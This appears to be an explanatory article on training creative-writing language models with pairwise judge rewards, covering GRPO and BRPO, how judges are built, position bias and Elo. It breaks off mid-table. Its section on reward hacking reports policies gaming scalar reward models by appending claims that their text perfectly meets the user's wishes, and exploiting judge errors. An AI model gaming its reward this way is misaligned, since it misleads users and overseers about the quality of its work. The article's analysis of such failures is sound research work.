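# Training creative writing models with pairwise generative rewards

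## Why training on fiction needs a judge

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by trial and error. The model writes several answers to the same request, a procedure scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Mathematics suits this well because a short program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical rule: the reward is 1 if the two answers are equivalent and −1 otherwise.

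No program can check whether a story is correct. If the request is for a short story about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work, one good draft might be a ghost story told in letters and another a comedy about a retirement party that nobody can reach by boat. The two may not share a single sentence or event, so a program that compared either one with a stored model answer would mostly measure whether the writer had the same idea. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses creative writing for its experiments partly for this reason.

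Someone or something therefore has to judge the writing. People could do it in principle, but training produces too many samples. The mathematics run in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, or more than nine million answers for one pass through the questions. Training with pairwise generative rewards instead uses a second language model to compare two drafts and pick the better one, usually after writing out reasons. Its choice becomes the reward. Since 2025 several groups have reported better writing from this method, but much of their evidence comes from other judge models, and human readers might not notice the improvement.

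### The training loop

In each round of training, the model being trained (the policy) receives a prompt and writes several drafts (rollouts), which together are called a group. The drafts differ because the model chooses each next word partly at random. A reward source gives each draft a score. The algorithm uses these scores to calculate an advantage for each draft, a signed number that sets how strongly to raise or lower the probability of the draft's words. It then adjusts the policy slightly in that direction, and the next round starts from the adjusted model. The policy learns only from how its own drafts scored and is never shown a better sentence to imitate.

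Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, computes the advantage from the group itself. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and credits a draft for beating the prediction. GRPO drops the extra network and uses the group's average instead. For a group of *G* drafts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of draft *i* is

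$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where *m* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.

In an invented example, four drafts of the lighthouse story score 9, 7, 7 and 1. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 3. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. Training makes the words of the best draft more likely, those of the two middling drafts slightly more likely, and those of the worst much less likely. Every word in a draft gets the same advantage, so even a splendid opening paragraph in the worst draft becomes less likely. Only averaging over many groups of drafts can correct this.

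Multiplying all four scores by ten, or adding fifty to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. The best of four bad drafts still gets a positive advantage, while four drafts with equal scores give the policy nothing to learn from. GRPO therefore compares drafts whatever kind of reward it uses, and *DeepSeekMath* presents this as a good fit for reward models trained on comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO runs often sample far more drafts per prompt than PPO runs do, because a draft's advantage depends entirely on how its score compares with the others.

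Clipping limits how far one batch of drafts can move the policy. Once a word's probability has shifted by more than a set fraction since the policy wrote the draft, shifting it further in the same direction doesn't increase the training objective.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model over the whole run. It subtracts from the training objective β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' word probabilities differ. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04, but some later recipes omit the penalty, including *AgentMath* (2025), which does so "to facilitate exploration". It is unclear how much protection the penalty offers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that it had about the same effect in their setup as stopping training early, though they warned that this result could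 be sensitive to their settings.

### Where the score comes from

The training loop accepts any number as a reward, sensible or not, so the quality of the result depends on the reward source. For writing, there are three main candidates.

A scalar reward model is a language model with an added final layer that gives a text a single number. It learns from pairs of texts for which people have chosen the one they prefer. The link between the choices and the number is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, state for a prompt *x* and two responses *y*₁ and *y*₂:

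$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one story scores 2 and the other 1, the formula predicts people will choose the higher-scoring story about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under its scores. The scalar model in *RLMR* (2025), a system for training creative writers, was trained on 200,000 such pairs.

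The second candidate is a language model that scores one text against a rubric. *RLMR* also includes one, which lists the prompt's requirements, checks the draft against each, and passes it only if it meets them all. This works for "under 500 words, in the second person, ending at a railway station", but it measures little of the story's quality. Other rubrics try to measure quality by averaging marks for several aspects of it. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used marks of this kind to choose its training prompts.

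Lei and colleagues used the commercial model Qwen-Plus as a pairwise judge to produce the reward. It compared each draft with a reference draft, written either by another model or by the policy before training, and the draft earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A scalar reward model also learns from pairs, but it then scores one text at a time, whereas a pairwise judge evaluates both texts together.

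That difference has a mathematical side. Any system of single scores has to be consistent: if story A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C. Real readers need not oblige. Someone might prefer A to B for the prose, B to C for the plot, and C to A for the ending. A pairwise judge can reproduce such a circle and a scalar model cannot, which is one reason Mahan and colleagues describe their approach as strictly more general than Bradley–Terry. (Whether a reward that goes round in circles is a good thing to train on is another matter.)

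### The case for comparing

Proponents of pairwise judging start from the weakness of absolute scores. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2026) argues that without a fixed reference, a score such as 8 out of 10 for a short story is ambiguous and varies with the difficulty of the prompt, a problem it calls calibration instability. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) had earlier argued that a model grading single answers may miss subtle differences between two of them, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Lei and colleagues make the same criticism of single-text grading in long-form writing, calling it less discriminating and noisier.

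The other argument for pairwise comparison is that people find it easier than scoring. Most readers can say which of two stories they liked better, but far fewer could defend giving a story a 7 rather than an 8. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported that people found comparisons easier to give than scores "in some domains", and Wei and colleagues cite that paper when they write that relative preference fits human intuition better. The people in the 2017 experiments watched one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. It is plausible that the finding extends to two-thousand-word stories, but the experiments do not establish this.

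Proponents also expect pairwise comparison to be harder to cheat. Jia and colleagues criticize scalar models for rewarding padded answers, and Wei and colleagues think a judge is less likely to favor a text just for being long when it compares two side by side.

Comparing drafts takes more computation than scoring each one separately. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of contestants. Four drafts make 6 pairs, 16 make 120, and 64 make 2,016. Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, but comparing each draft with a single reference draft requires fewer comparisons.

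### Reward hacking, position bias and Elo

A policy is reward hacking when it raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors without writing better. Jia and colleagues report that creative writing models trained with scalar rewards often append a long explanation of how perfectly the text meets the user's wishes, even when it doesn't. These explanations evidently raised the reward model's scores. Another judge might overrate purple prose, in which ornament and metaphor add little meaning.

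Reward hacking is hard to spot during training because the reward keeps going up. Gao and colleagues demonstrated it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score the policy was trained on kept rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same argument applies to pairwise judges, because they are also imperfect models of what readers like.

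Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a text because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred an answer by GPT-3.5 to one by a smaller model, Vicuna, but preferred Vicuna's when they swapped the order. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 did so 23.8% of the time. Their cautious remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed, and to count a win only if the same text wins both times.

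In those tests, most of the judges favoured the first text. Lei and colleagues relied on that pattern and always put the policy's draft second, to make winning harder and avoid a second comparison. Newer measurements make this look risky. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the first answer shown on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model favoured the second text in 273 of the 329 cases where order affected its verdict. Since the same model can favour either position depending on the test, an order that handicaps the policy in one setup may help it in another. The only safe course is to measure the bias of the actual judge on the actual task.

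Elo, the rating system from chess, turns many wins and losses into one number per contestant. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula with different units, and Christiano and colleagues explain their learned rewards by analogy to it. For writing models, the contestants are policies or stages of training, and a judge decides each game, so the ratings apply only to that judge and that set of contestants. Raychev and colleagues fit separate ratings for each judge and warn against reading them on one scale. We can't conclude, for example, that a policy rated 900 under one judge is stronger than a policy rated 700 under another.

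### From video clips to short stories

A 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues brought learning a reward from comparisons to modern neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of clips, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Language researchers then used the same method, with a scalar reward model, for summaries, question answering and general assistance.

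In 2023 Zheng and colleagues examined how far a language model could replace human raters. With only a prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on chatbot answers over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Two papers in 2024 described language models trained specifically for judging. In one of them, *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning about a solution and finish with Yes or No. When they used it to pick the best of several attempts at grade-school mathematics problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Their verifier judged one solution at a time, and the problems had known answers.

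Mahan and colleagues applied the approach to pairs of responses, though their work was not about fiction. Without extra training, their judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, matched the labels in a general instruction-following dataset 52% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. Training it on its own reasoning, both good and bad, raised agreement to about 74%. This was level with scalar models, and the judge outperformed them on material unlike its training data.

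By April 2025, *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) had combined a pairwise judge with a pairwise version of PPO for general use. The first writing models trained on pairwise comparisons followed within months. Jia and colleagues built a judge for creative writing and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on its judgments. Lei and colleagues trained smaller models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each time the policy beat its reference draft, they gave it a stronger one to beat.

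## How a pairwise judge of writing is built

Jia and colleagues published the full prompt and training recipe for Writing-Zero's judge, so it is a good system to follow from raw data to verdict. The judge and the writing model both started as Qwen3-32B-Base, an open 32-billion-parameter model that had been trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Most of the data was in Chinese.

### From 200,000 pairs to 10,000

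The team had about 200,000 pairs of responses, each labeled with the preferred response, and about 30,000 of the pairs concerned writing. The team trained a scalar reward model on all the pairs, then used it to score the writing pairs. They kept about 10,000 writing pairs in which the preferred response scored high and the rejected one scored well below it.

This filter removed many mislabelled pairs, but it also removed close calls. If the label favoured a quiet story and the scalar model scored a showy one higher, the filter probably removed the pair. So a judge meant to improve on scalar reward models learned mostly from pairs that a scalar model could already rank clearly.

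### What the judge has to write

The prompt tells the judge to first classify the request, for example as creative writing, daily conversation or code. The judge then writes criteria for that request, each with a scale from 1 to 10, and compares the two texts on every criterion. Next it gives the criteria weights that add up to 100% and calculates a weighted average for each text. Finally, it writes the two averages in a marked box so that a program can find them.

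Jia and colleagues adapted the routine from an earlier method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, which could handle a single response or several at once. They restricted it to pairs because they found that additional responses distracted the judge. They also allowed fractional final scores between 0 and 10, whereas the earlier method used whole numbers.

The prompt gives the judge four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. The judge also adds its own criteria for each case. The four general criteria aren't specific to creative writing, so anything about voice, character or plot has to come from the criteria the judge adds.

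In the paper's sample verdict, the judge compares two responses to a school essay prompt. The writer must draw a lesson, in at least 800 characters, from a fable about two ants that want to get past a wall. One keeps climbing and falling off, while the other walks around and finds the food. The first essay argues that perseverance and wisdom need each other. The second praises process over results and never mentions the ants. The judge gave the first essay 9.54 and the second 4.5, and few readers would disagree with its choice.

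The judge gave 55% of the total weight to the four general criteria and the rest to understanding of the theme, argument, evidence and language. It also scored the essays for originality, 8 for the first and 6 for the second, but gave originality no weight. This omission didn't change the result for this pair, but it could decide the result between two competent stories if one were fresh and the other stale.

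### Teaching the judge to pick the labelled winner

Before reinforcement learning, the judge needed examples of the routine done properly. Jia and colleagues took 1,000 of their 10,000 pairs, presented each in both orders, and had the commercial model Claude-3.5-Sonnet write the criteria, critiques and scores. Claude gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. The team kept a pair only if Claude scored the labelled winner higher in both orders. Five hundred pairs passed, which gave 1,000 examples, and the team trained the judge on them for one pass.

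Claude judged half of the pairs correctly in both orders, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. The filter had already selected these pairs for being clear, so the result suggests that the labels either were still noisy or reflected preferences that differed from Claude's.

The judge itself then went through GRPO. For each pair it wrote a group of critiques, and a simple rule scored them, with the label playing the part that the known answer plays in mathematics. A format reward gave 1 if both scores lay between 0 and 10, and −1 otherwise. The accuracy reward depended on *S*_c, the judge's score for the preferred text, and *S*_r, its score for the rejected one:

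$$R_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_c - S_r \ge 2 \\ (S_c - S_r)/2 & \text{if } 0 < S_c - S_r < 2 \\ 0 & \text{if } S_c = S_r \\ -1 & \text{if } S_c < S_r \end{cases}$$

The 2 in the formula is the margin, so a correct verdict earns the full reward only if the scores are at least two points apart. Here is an invented group of four verdicts on the same pair, with the advantages GRPO would compute from their accuracy rewards.

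| Score for preferred text | Score for rejected text | Accuracy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 6.0 | 6.5 | −1 | −1.52 |

All four verdicts have valid scores, so adding the format reward would not change the advantages.

Jia and colleagues introduced the margin because the judge had trouble separating texts that differ only slightly. A correct verdict earns a smaller reward when the gap between the scores is narrow, but the penalty for a wrong one is the same whatever the gap. If the judge has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with a gap of two points, and 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 with a gap of one point, which is worse than declaring a tie. Whenever the judge picks a winner, it therefore does best to separate the scores by at least two points. The training doesn't reward it for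 making the size of the gap reflect how much better one story is.

### Correcting for position

After training on the 1,000 starting examples, the judge tended to favour the second text, even though every pair had appeared in both orders and Claude, which wrote the examples, had leaned towards the first. Evidently, showing each pair in both orders does not by itself prevent a preference for one position.

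During GRPO, the share of verdicts favouring the first text drifted towards 50% but still swung from batch to batch. To steady it, Jia and colleagues weighted the advantage of each correct verdict. If 60 out of 100 verdicts in a batch favour the first text and 40 the second, the advantage of a correct verdict for the first text is multiplied by 40/50, or 0.8, and that of a correct verdict for the second by 60/50, or 1.2. Wrong verdicts keep their ordinary advantage. With this weighting, the swings became visibly smaller.

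A judge that picks the first text 50% of the time may still be biased by order. It could favor whichever text comes first in half the pairs and whichever comes second in the other half, so that order decides every verdict. Only testing the same pairs in both orders, as the team did to select Claude's examples, can rule this out.

### Why training stopped early

Jia and colleagues discarded any pair for which the judge's verdicts in a group were all right or all wrong, because the judge learns little from such a group. The share of pairs discarded grew during training and passed 95% in the later stages. The judge then had to write a huge number of critiques to fill a batch, and they halted the run. Accuracy on the test set had not clearly levelled off, and they describe the judge they then used as probably sub-optimal.

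The 95% discard rate includes groups the judge got entirely wrong as well as those it got entirely right, so it doesn't show that the judge had mastered nearly all its material. On unseen creative writing, the finished judge picked the labelled winner less than 60% of the time. It seems to have become consistent on its training pairs well before it became good at judging new ones.

### Reasons borrowed from a teacher

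*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes another judge from Alibaba, part of a system called RLCS (Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling). It works on a narrower task, in which the writing model continues a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next part. The judge compares two continuations on criteria such as coherence, originality, emotional engagement and whether the characters behave like themselves.

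According to the main text, professional screenwriters labelled over 4,000 pairs of stories. They recorded only which story was better, so Li and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro, a commercial Google model, to generate the reasons. Gemini judged every pair in both orders, and the team kept its reasoning only where both verdicts matched the label. About 1,400 examples remained, roughly a third of the pairs.

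The GRPO stage used the pairs on which Gemini failed. At this stage the judge needs only the label, since it writes its own reasons and receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This is a sensible use of these pairs because Gemini's verdicts on them were either inconsistent or different from the screenwriters', so they offer the best chance of teaching the judge something it couldn't learn from Gemini. Li and colleagues then added pairs with no human label, on which several commercial models all chose the same story in both orders. These added pairs can only train the judge to match the other models' verdicts.

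RLCS also weights each reward according to the judge's confidence, measured by entropy, which is high when the judge's probabilities are spread over many possible next words. It multiplies the reward by 1.5 for confident errors and uncertain correct verdicts, by 1 for uncertain errors, and by 0.5 for confident correct verdicts. Li and colleagues want to keep the judge from overlearning what it has already learned, but this weighting can also make correct verdicts less likely. Suppose four verdicts on one pair are all correct, two of them confident and two uncertain. The weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and their mean is 1. RLCS subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the confident verdicts get an advantage of −0.5, and training makes them less likely.

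One benefit is that the judge can still learn from a group with unanimous verdicts, which Writing-Zero had to discard. The drawback is that the weights steadily push the judge towards less certain verdicts. Li and colleagues report that entropy kept rising as they trained their largest judge, and they present this as healthy exploration, but the weights alone might account for some of the rise.

The paper's account of the labels is inconsistent. The main text credits the 4,000 pairs to screenwriters and says the leftover pairs were used in the GRPO stage. An appendix states that the preference data for training the judge came from "machine annotations generated by large language models", with several models voting. The same appendix later describes a mixture of human judgments for the supervised stage and machine consensus for GRPO. It also reproduces the prompt for the machine labellers,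 which asks for the core dramatic purpose of the scene and then for marks on plot, character, logic and pacing. Both parts of the paper state that screenwriters labelled the separate test set of 500 pairs. Since it is unclear how much human taste went into the training, the claim that the judge matches human taste rests on that test.

### Criteria written before the drafts are read

AC-GenRM, the judge in Wei and colleagues' UniCreative system, first reads only the request and writes criteria for it. These might be a plot twist and atmosphere for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. It then reads the two texts and picks the better one. Wei and colleagues trained the judge with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, raising the probability of the correct label given the request, the criteria and both texts. They made two passes over the training data, which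 consisted of 43,000 samples from LitBench, a collection of preferences between stories, and 6,000 from a set of Chinese greetings.

To counter position bias, AC-GenRM's training swapped the two texts half the time, so that position carried no information about the label. Swapping takes little compute and, unlike asking the judge twice, adds none to each later verdict. But Writing-Zero's judge picked up a position bias from perfectly balanced examples. AC-GenRM had far more examples, which may well help, but only testing the finished judge in both orders would show whether it is biased.

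Wei and colleagues trained the judge on sequences of at most 5,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the request and the judge's reasons. Their writing model could produce up to 4,000 tokens for a single draft. Even though the system removes any outline before judging, two drafts near that limit could together exceed the longest sequence in the judge's training.

### The writer as its own judge

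Moonshot AI used the model it was training as its own judge. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on the company's general-purpose model of about a trillion parameters, describes the method. The company first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of public and private preference data to give it some competence as a critic. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several responses to a prompt, then compared them in pairs to rank them all.

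Rubrics guide the comparisons. Some express the general values that Moonshot wants in an assistant, some are rules against reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot can mark a rubric as mandatory, but the model can still weigh the rubrics against the standards it learned in training.

A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean lists two of the prescriptive rules. The rule against initial praise targets the habit of opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and the rule against justification targets the self-congratulatory explanations that scalar rewards had encouraged. The tutorial lists the general values as clarity, conversational fluency and objective interaction.

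Breunig (2025) argues in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* that a rough rubric like this need not capture every nuance of good writing, as long as its categories are consistent enough to steer improvement and specific enough to resist gaming. That is persuasive for the ban on praise, which is easy to check and rarely does harm. The general values fit fiction less well, since there may be good reasons for a story told by a liar to be neither clear nor objective. A ban on self-justification may also discourage honest caveats along with boasting, because both are remarks the model makes about its own answer.

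Moonshot also updates the critic throughout training, using K2's answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. The idea is that this will also improve the critic's judgment of answers that a program can't check. This is plausible for factual accuracy or logical consistency, and perhaps for spotting plot holes. It is much less obvious that training on mathematics helps the critic distinguish a moving last line from a sentimental one.

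According to the report, one advantage is that the critic's standards change "in lockstep" with the writer. A fixed judge can become less reliable as the drafts grow unlike anything it saw in training. But a judge that changes with the writer can reinforce the writer's habits. If the model starts to favor a phrase, the writer may use it more often and the critic may reward it, with no outside check. Writing-Zero's judge has the same origins as the writer and may share its blind spots, but it doesn't learn new ones from the writer's drafts.

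### Adapting the criteria to the pair

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind Writing-Zero, argues that trained judges depend on noisy preference labels, pick up shortcuts from their datasets and can lose some of the general competence of the model they started from. These criticisms also apply to the team's earlier method. The new system, OpenRS, instead uses an ordinary language model as the judge, without training it to judge, and relies on carefully written instructions.

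The judge begins by listing the important differences between the two texts. From these, and from a general guideline called a meta-rubric, it writes weighted criteria for this pair only. On each criterion it gives a mark from −2 (the first text is much worse) to 2 (much better). A program outside the judge then computes the weighted average

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *v*_k is the mark on criterion *k* and *w*_k its weight. Separate checks on matters such as word count add to the reward or subtract from it.

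In an invented example, the judge compares two drafts of the lighthouse story. The first is slightly better on atmosphere (a mark of 1, with a weight of 5), much worse in its dialogue (−2, weight 3) and much better in its ending (2, weight 2). The score is (5 − 6 + 4)/10 = 0.3, a narrow win for the first draft. If atmosphere and dialogue swap weights, the score becomes (3 − 10 + 4)/10 = −0.3 and the second draft wins. The marks are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on the weights set by the judge. The benefit of this method is that anyone can see that the judge's choice of weights decided the result.

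To counter position bias, OpenRS follows Zheng and colleagues in judging each pair in both orders, and it records "Same" if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of times the judge has to run, and the default judge has 235 billion parameters.

The process still uses preference labels. To improve the general part of the meta-rubric, a second model proposes additions, deletions and changes, and the judge applies each version to about 2,000 pairs with human labels. The versions that agree most often with the labels go on to the next round. For particular fields, including creative writing, human experts review the judge's mistakes and approve changes to the text. This process changes a document instead of the model's parameters, so people can read and correct what was learned.

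OpenRS writes the criteria after listing the differences between the two texts, while AC-GenRM writes them from the request alone. When Jia and colleagues tested a version of OpenRS that wrote the criteria from the request alone, agreement with the labels on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 90.7% to 86.2%. It fell only to 88.9% when the judge could see both texts but skipped the list of differences. Scoring each text separately under the same principles gave 86.1%, which supports comparing them. The test covers chat, reasoning and safety, however, and results could differ for fiction. Fixing the criteria in advance also has some merit, because every draft written for a prompt then faces the same standard and the judge can't settle on a favourite first and choose criteria to suit it.

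### What the written critique adds

Writing a critique lets the judge examine the texts before choosing between them. Mahan and colleagues' untrained judge improved a good deal when it reasoned first. The critique can also fit the request, so that the judge looks for jokes in a satire and dread in a ghost story. People can then inspect the critique for problems in the judgment. The scores 9.54 and 4.5 alone would not have shown that originality had been given no weight.

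The writing model never sees the judge's reasoning. It receives only a reward of 1 if its draft beats the reference draft and −1 if it loses. Li and colleagues credit their judge's rich, multi-dimensional feedback with guiding the model towards better stories, but a paragraph on why the dialogue falls flat can help only by making that reward more accurate. It takes experiments to tell whether a judge that reasons trains a better writer than one that gives only a verdict.

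The training also doesn't ensure that the critique is true. Writing-Zero and RLCS reward the judge for its final choice, and GRPO gives every word of a critique the same credit. If the judge praises a metaphor that isn't in the story but still picks the labelled winner, training makes the false praise more likely, along with the rest of the critique. This is a smaller problem in mathematics, because a faulty derivation seldom produces the right number, while a faulty critique of two stories has an even chance of picking the right one.

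The judge can make even arithmetic errors without penalty. In the verdict on the ants, the weighted marks for the first essay add up to 9.55, and the judge wrote 9.54. The error is trivial, but the accuracy reward would be the same if the judge had made up the total. OpenRS prevents such errors by having a program calculate the sum, but it cannot check in the same way whether the marks are fair. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem in their 2026 paper, writing that trained judges remain brittle on unfamiliar material "despite textual rationales".

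The screenwriters who labelled Li and colleagues' 500 test pairs also wrote down why they preferred one story to the other, so the judge's reasons could be checked against theirs. But the judge's accuracy figure measures only how often it chose the same story as the screenwriters.

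## How comparisons become training updates

A pairwise judge picks the better of two drafts, but the training loop needs a number for every draft in the group. A training method therefore has to specify which drafts to compare, how to turn wins into rewards, and how to handle lopsided or contradictory verdicts. These choices determine what the policy learns and how often the judge has to run.

### BRPO

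Jia and colleagues trained Writing-Zero with Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which they adapted from GRPO. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of *G* drafts, and the algorithm draws one of them at random as the reference draft. The judge compares every draft in the group with this reference and gives both texts a score. The draft's reward depends only on which score is higher:

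$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \text{ in every vote} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The words "in every vote" matter only if the judge evaluates each pair more than once. GRPO would now subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation. BRPO skips both steps and uses *R*_i as the advantage.

Before the update, the algorithm drops any group that is too lopsided, which means any group where

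$$\frac{\left|\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i\right|}{G} > 0.6$$

A group of 16 is kept if it has between 4 and 12 wins. With 11 wins and 5 losses, for example, the rewards add up to 6, so the average reward is 6/16, or 0.375, and the group is kept. With 13 wins and 3 losses, the rewards add up to 10, so the average is 10/16, or 0.625, and the group is dropped.

The filter is necessary because the reference may be an outlier. If it is unusually weak, almost every draft beats it, and BRPO would make almost every draft more likely, good or bad. Such a filter is less necessary in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward. In the group with 11 wins, BRPO gives each winner an advantage of 1 and each loser −1. GRPO would give them 0.67 and −1.48, so the upward and downward pushes would balance across the group.

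Jia and colleagues considered using the best draft from an earlier round as the reference, but that draft goes out of date as the policy improves. A random member of the current group is always about as good as the policy. Li and colleagues use this conversion in their story-writing system, RLCS, but pass the rewards to GRPO.

Suppose the judge is perfectly consistent and ranks the 16 drafts from best to worst, with the reference counted as a loss against itself. The filter then keeps a group only if the reference ranks between 5th and 13th, so it drops 7 groups out of 16. In the remaining groups, the best four drafts always beat the reference and get the same advantage, so BRPO can't distinguish the best draft from the other three. If the judge instead picks winners at random, the wins cluster around the middle and the filter drops only about 2% of groups. Real judges fall somewhere in between,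 but the filter measures only the balance of wins and losses, not the quality of the verdicts.

### What BRPO optimizes

BRPO never estimates how good a draft is in absolute terms, so it helps to ask what its rewards add up to over many rounds. Let *w* be the probability that the judge prefers a given draft to a random draft from the same policy. Leave out ties and the filter for the moment. The draft gets 1 with probability *w* and −1 with probability 1 − *w*, so its expected advantage is

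$$\mathbb{E}[A] = (1)\,w + (-1)(1 - w) = 2w - 1$$

A lighthouse story that would beat 90% of the policy's drafts scores 0.8 on average, one that would beat half of them scores 0, and one that would beat 20% scores −0.6. Each update therefore raises, on average, the chance that the policy's new drafts would beat the ones it wrote before the update.

A draft that wins 90% of its comparisons early in training will win only half of them once most of the policy's drafts are as good, and its expected advantage will fall to zero. This keeps the task at a sensible level of difficulty without manual adjustment.

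However, a policy can keep beating its previous version without improving. A judge might prefer comedies to romances, ghost stories to comedies, and romances to ghost stories. With this judge, a policy that starts out writing romances could learn to write comedies, then ghost stories, then romances again, beating its previous version at every step. A scalar reward model can't cause this cycle because it scores every story on a single scale.

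### When the advantages average zero

Jia and colleagues state that BRPO's advantages have an expected value of zero and therefore need no further normalization. The expected value is zero if each draft is equally likely to be drawn as the reference and the judge's preference between two drafts doesn't depend on which one is the reference. Suppose the judge picks draft X with probability *p* and draft Y with probability 1 − *p*. X has an expected advantage of 2*p* − 1 when Y is the reference, and Y has an expected advantage of 1 − 2*p* when X is the reference. These cancel, so the average over many groups is zero. The average within a single group can still be far from zero, as in the one with 11 wins.

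Several common factors break this symmetry. Ties count as losses, so a judge that declares a tie in 10% of comparisons lowers the average to −0.1. If the draft always comes first and the judge picks the first text 60% of the time, the average is 0.2. Even with a flawless judge, the average in a group of 16 falls by about 0.06 because the reference counts as a loss against itself.

Requiring two wins has a much larger effect. If the judge picks at random and the two votes are independent, a draft wins both only a quarter of the time, so its expected advantage is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. More generally, a draft that wins each vote with probability *p* has an expected advantage of 2*p*² − 1.

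Jia and colleagues tried two votes and left open whether a split decision should count as 0 instead of −1. There is an algebraic reason to prefer 0. If the draft wins each vote with probability *p*, it would get 1 with probability *p*² and −1 with probability (1 − *p*)², so its expected reward would be 2*p* − 1, the same as with a single vote.

| Chance of winning one vote | One vote | Two votes, split counts as −1 | Two votes, split counts as 0 |
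|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.82 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A constant offset does limited harm by itself. It pushes down every draft equally, so it favours none over another, and its effect cancels over many samples, though it adds noise. But the strict rule also changes the spacing between rewards. A draft that wins 70% of its votes gets a reward of roughly zero, so the policy learns mainly from drafts that win almost every time. The strict rule also causes the filter to drop too many groups. If the judge chose at random and there were two votes, a group of 16 would average fewer than four wins, and the filter would drop nearly half of all groups.

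### Adding rules to the comparison

Wei and colleagues train UniCreative with Adaptive Constraint Preference Optimization (ACPO), which also takes its reference drafts from the group. ACPO draws a separate reference for each draft from the remaining drafts, rather than one reference for the whole group. The reward is 2 if the draft wins the comparison and −2 if it loses.

Giving each draft a separate opponent prevents a single outlier from raising or lowering the whole group's scores, but the ranking then depends partly on which opponent each draft gets. The second-best draft might be compared with the best and lose, while the second-worst is compared with the worst and wins. BRPO compares every draft with the same reference, so a consistent judge can't reverse two drafts in this way.

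ACPO then subtracts penalties for breaking two rules. UniCreative's policy can write an outline before the text. The first rule requires an outline for long pieces and forbids one for short pieces, and a draft that breaks it loses 5 points. The second rule penalizes long pieces that are too short and short pieces that are too long. This penalty grows the further the length is off, up to 5 points. The total reward therefore ranges from −12 to 2. Finally, ACPO normalizes the totals within the group, as GRPO does.

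The penalty for a wrong format is larger than the 4-point difference between a win and a loss, so a winning draft in the wrong format can score lower than a losing draft in the right one. Here is an invented group of four drafts of a greeting-card verse, all of acceptable length.

| Draft | Comparison | Outline penalty | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (win) | 0 | 2 | 1.69 |
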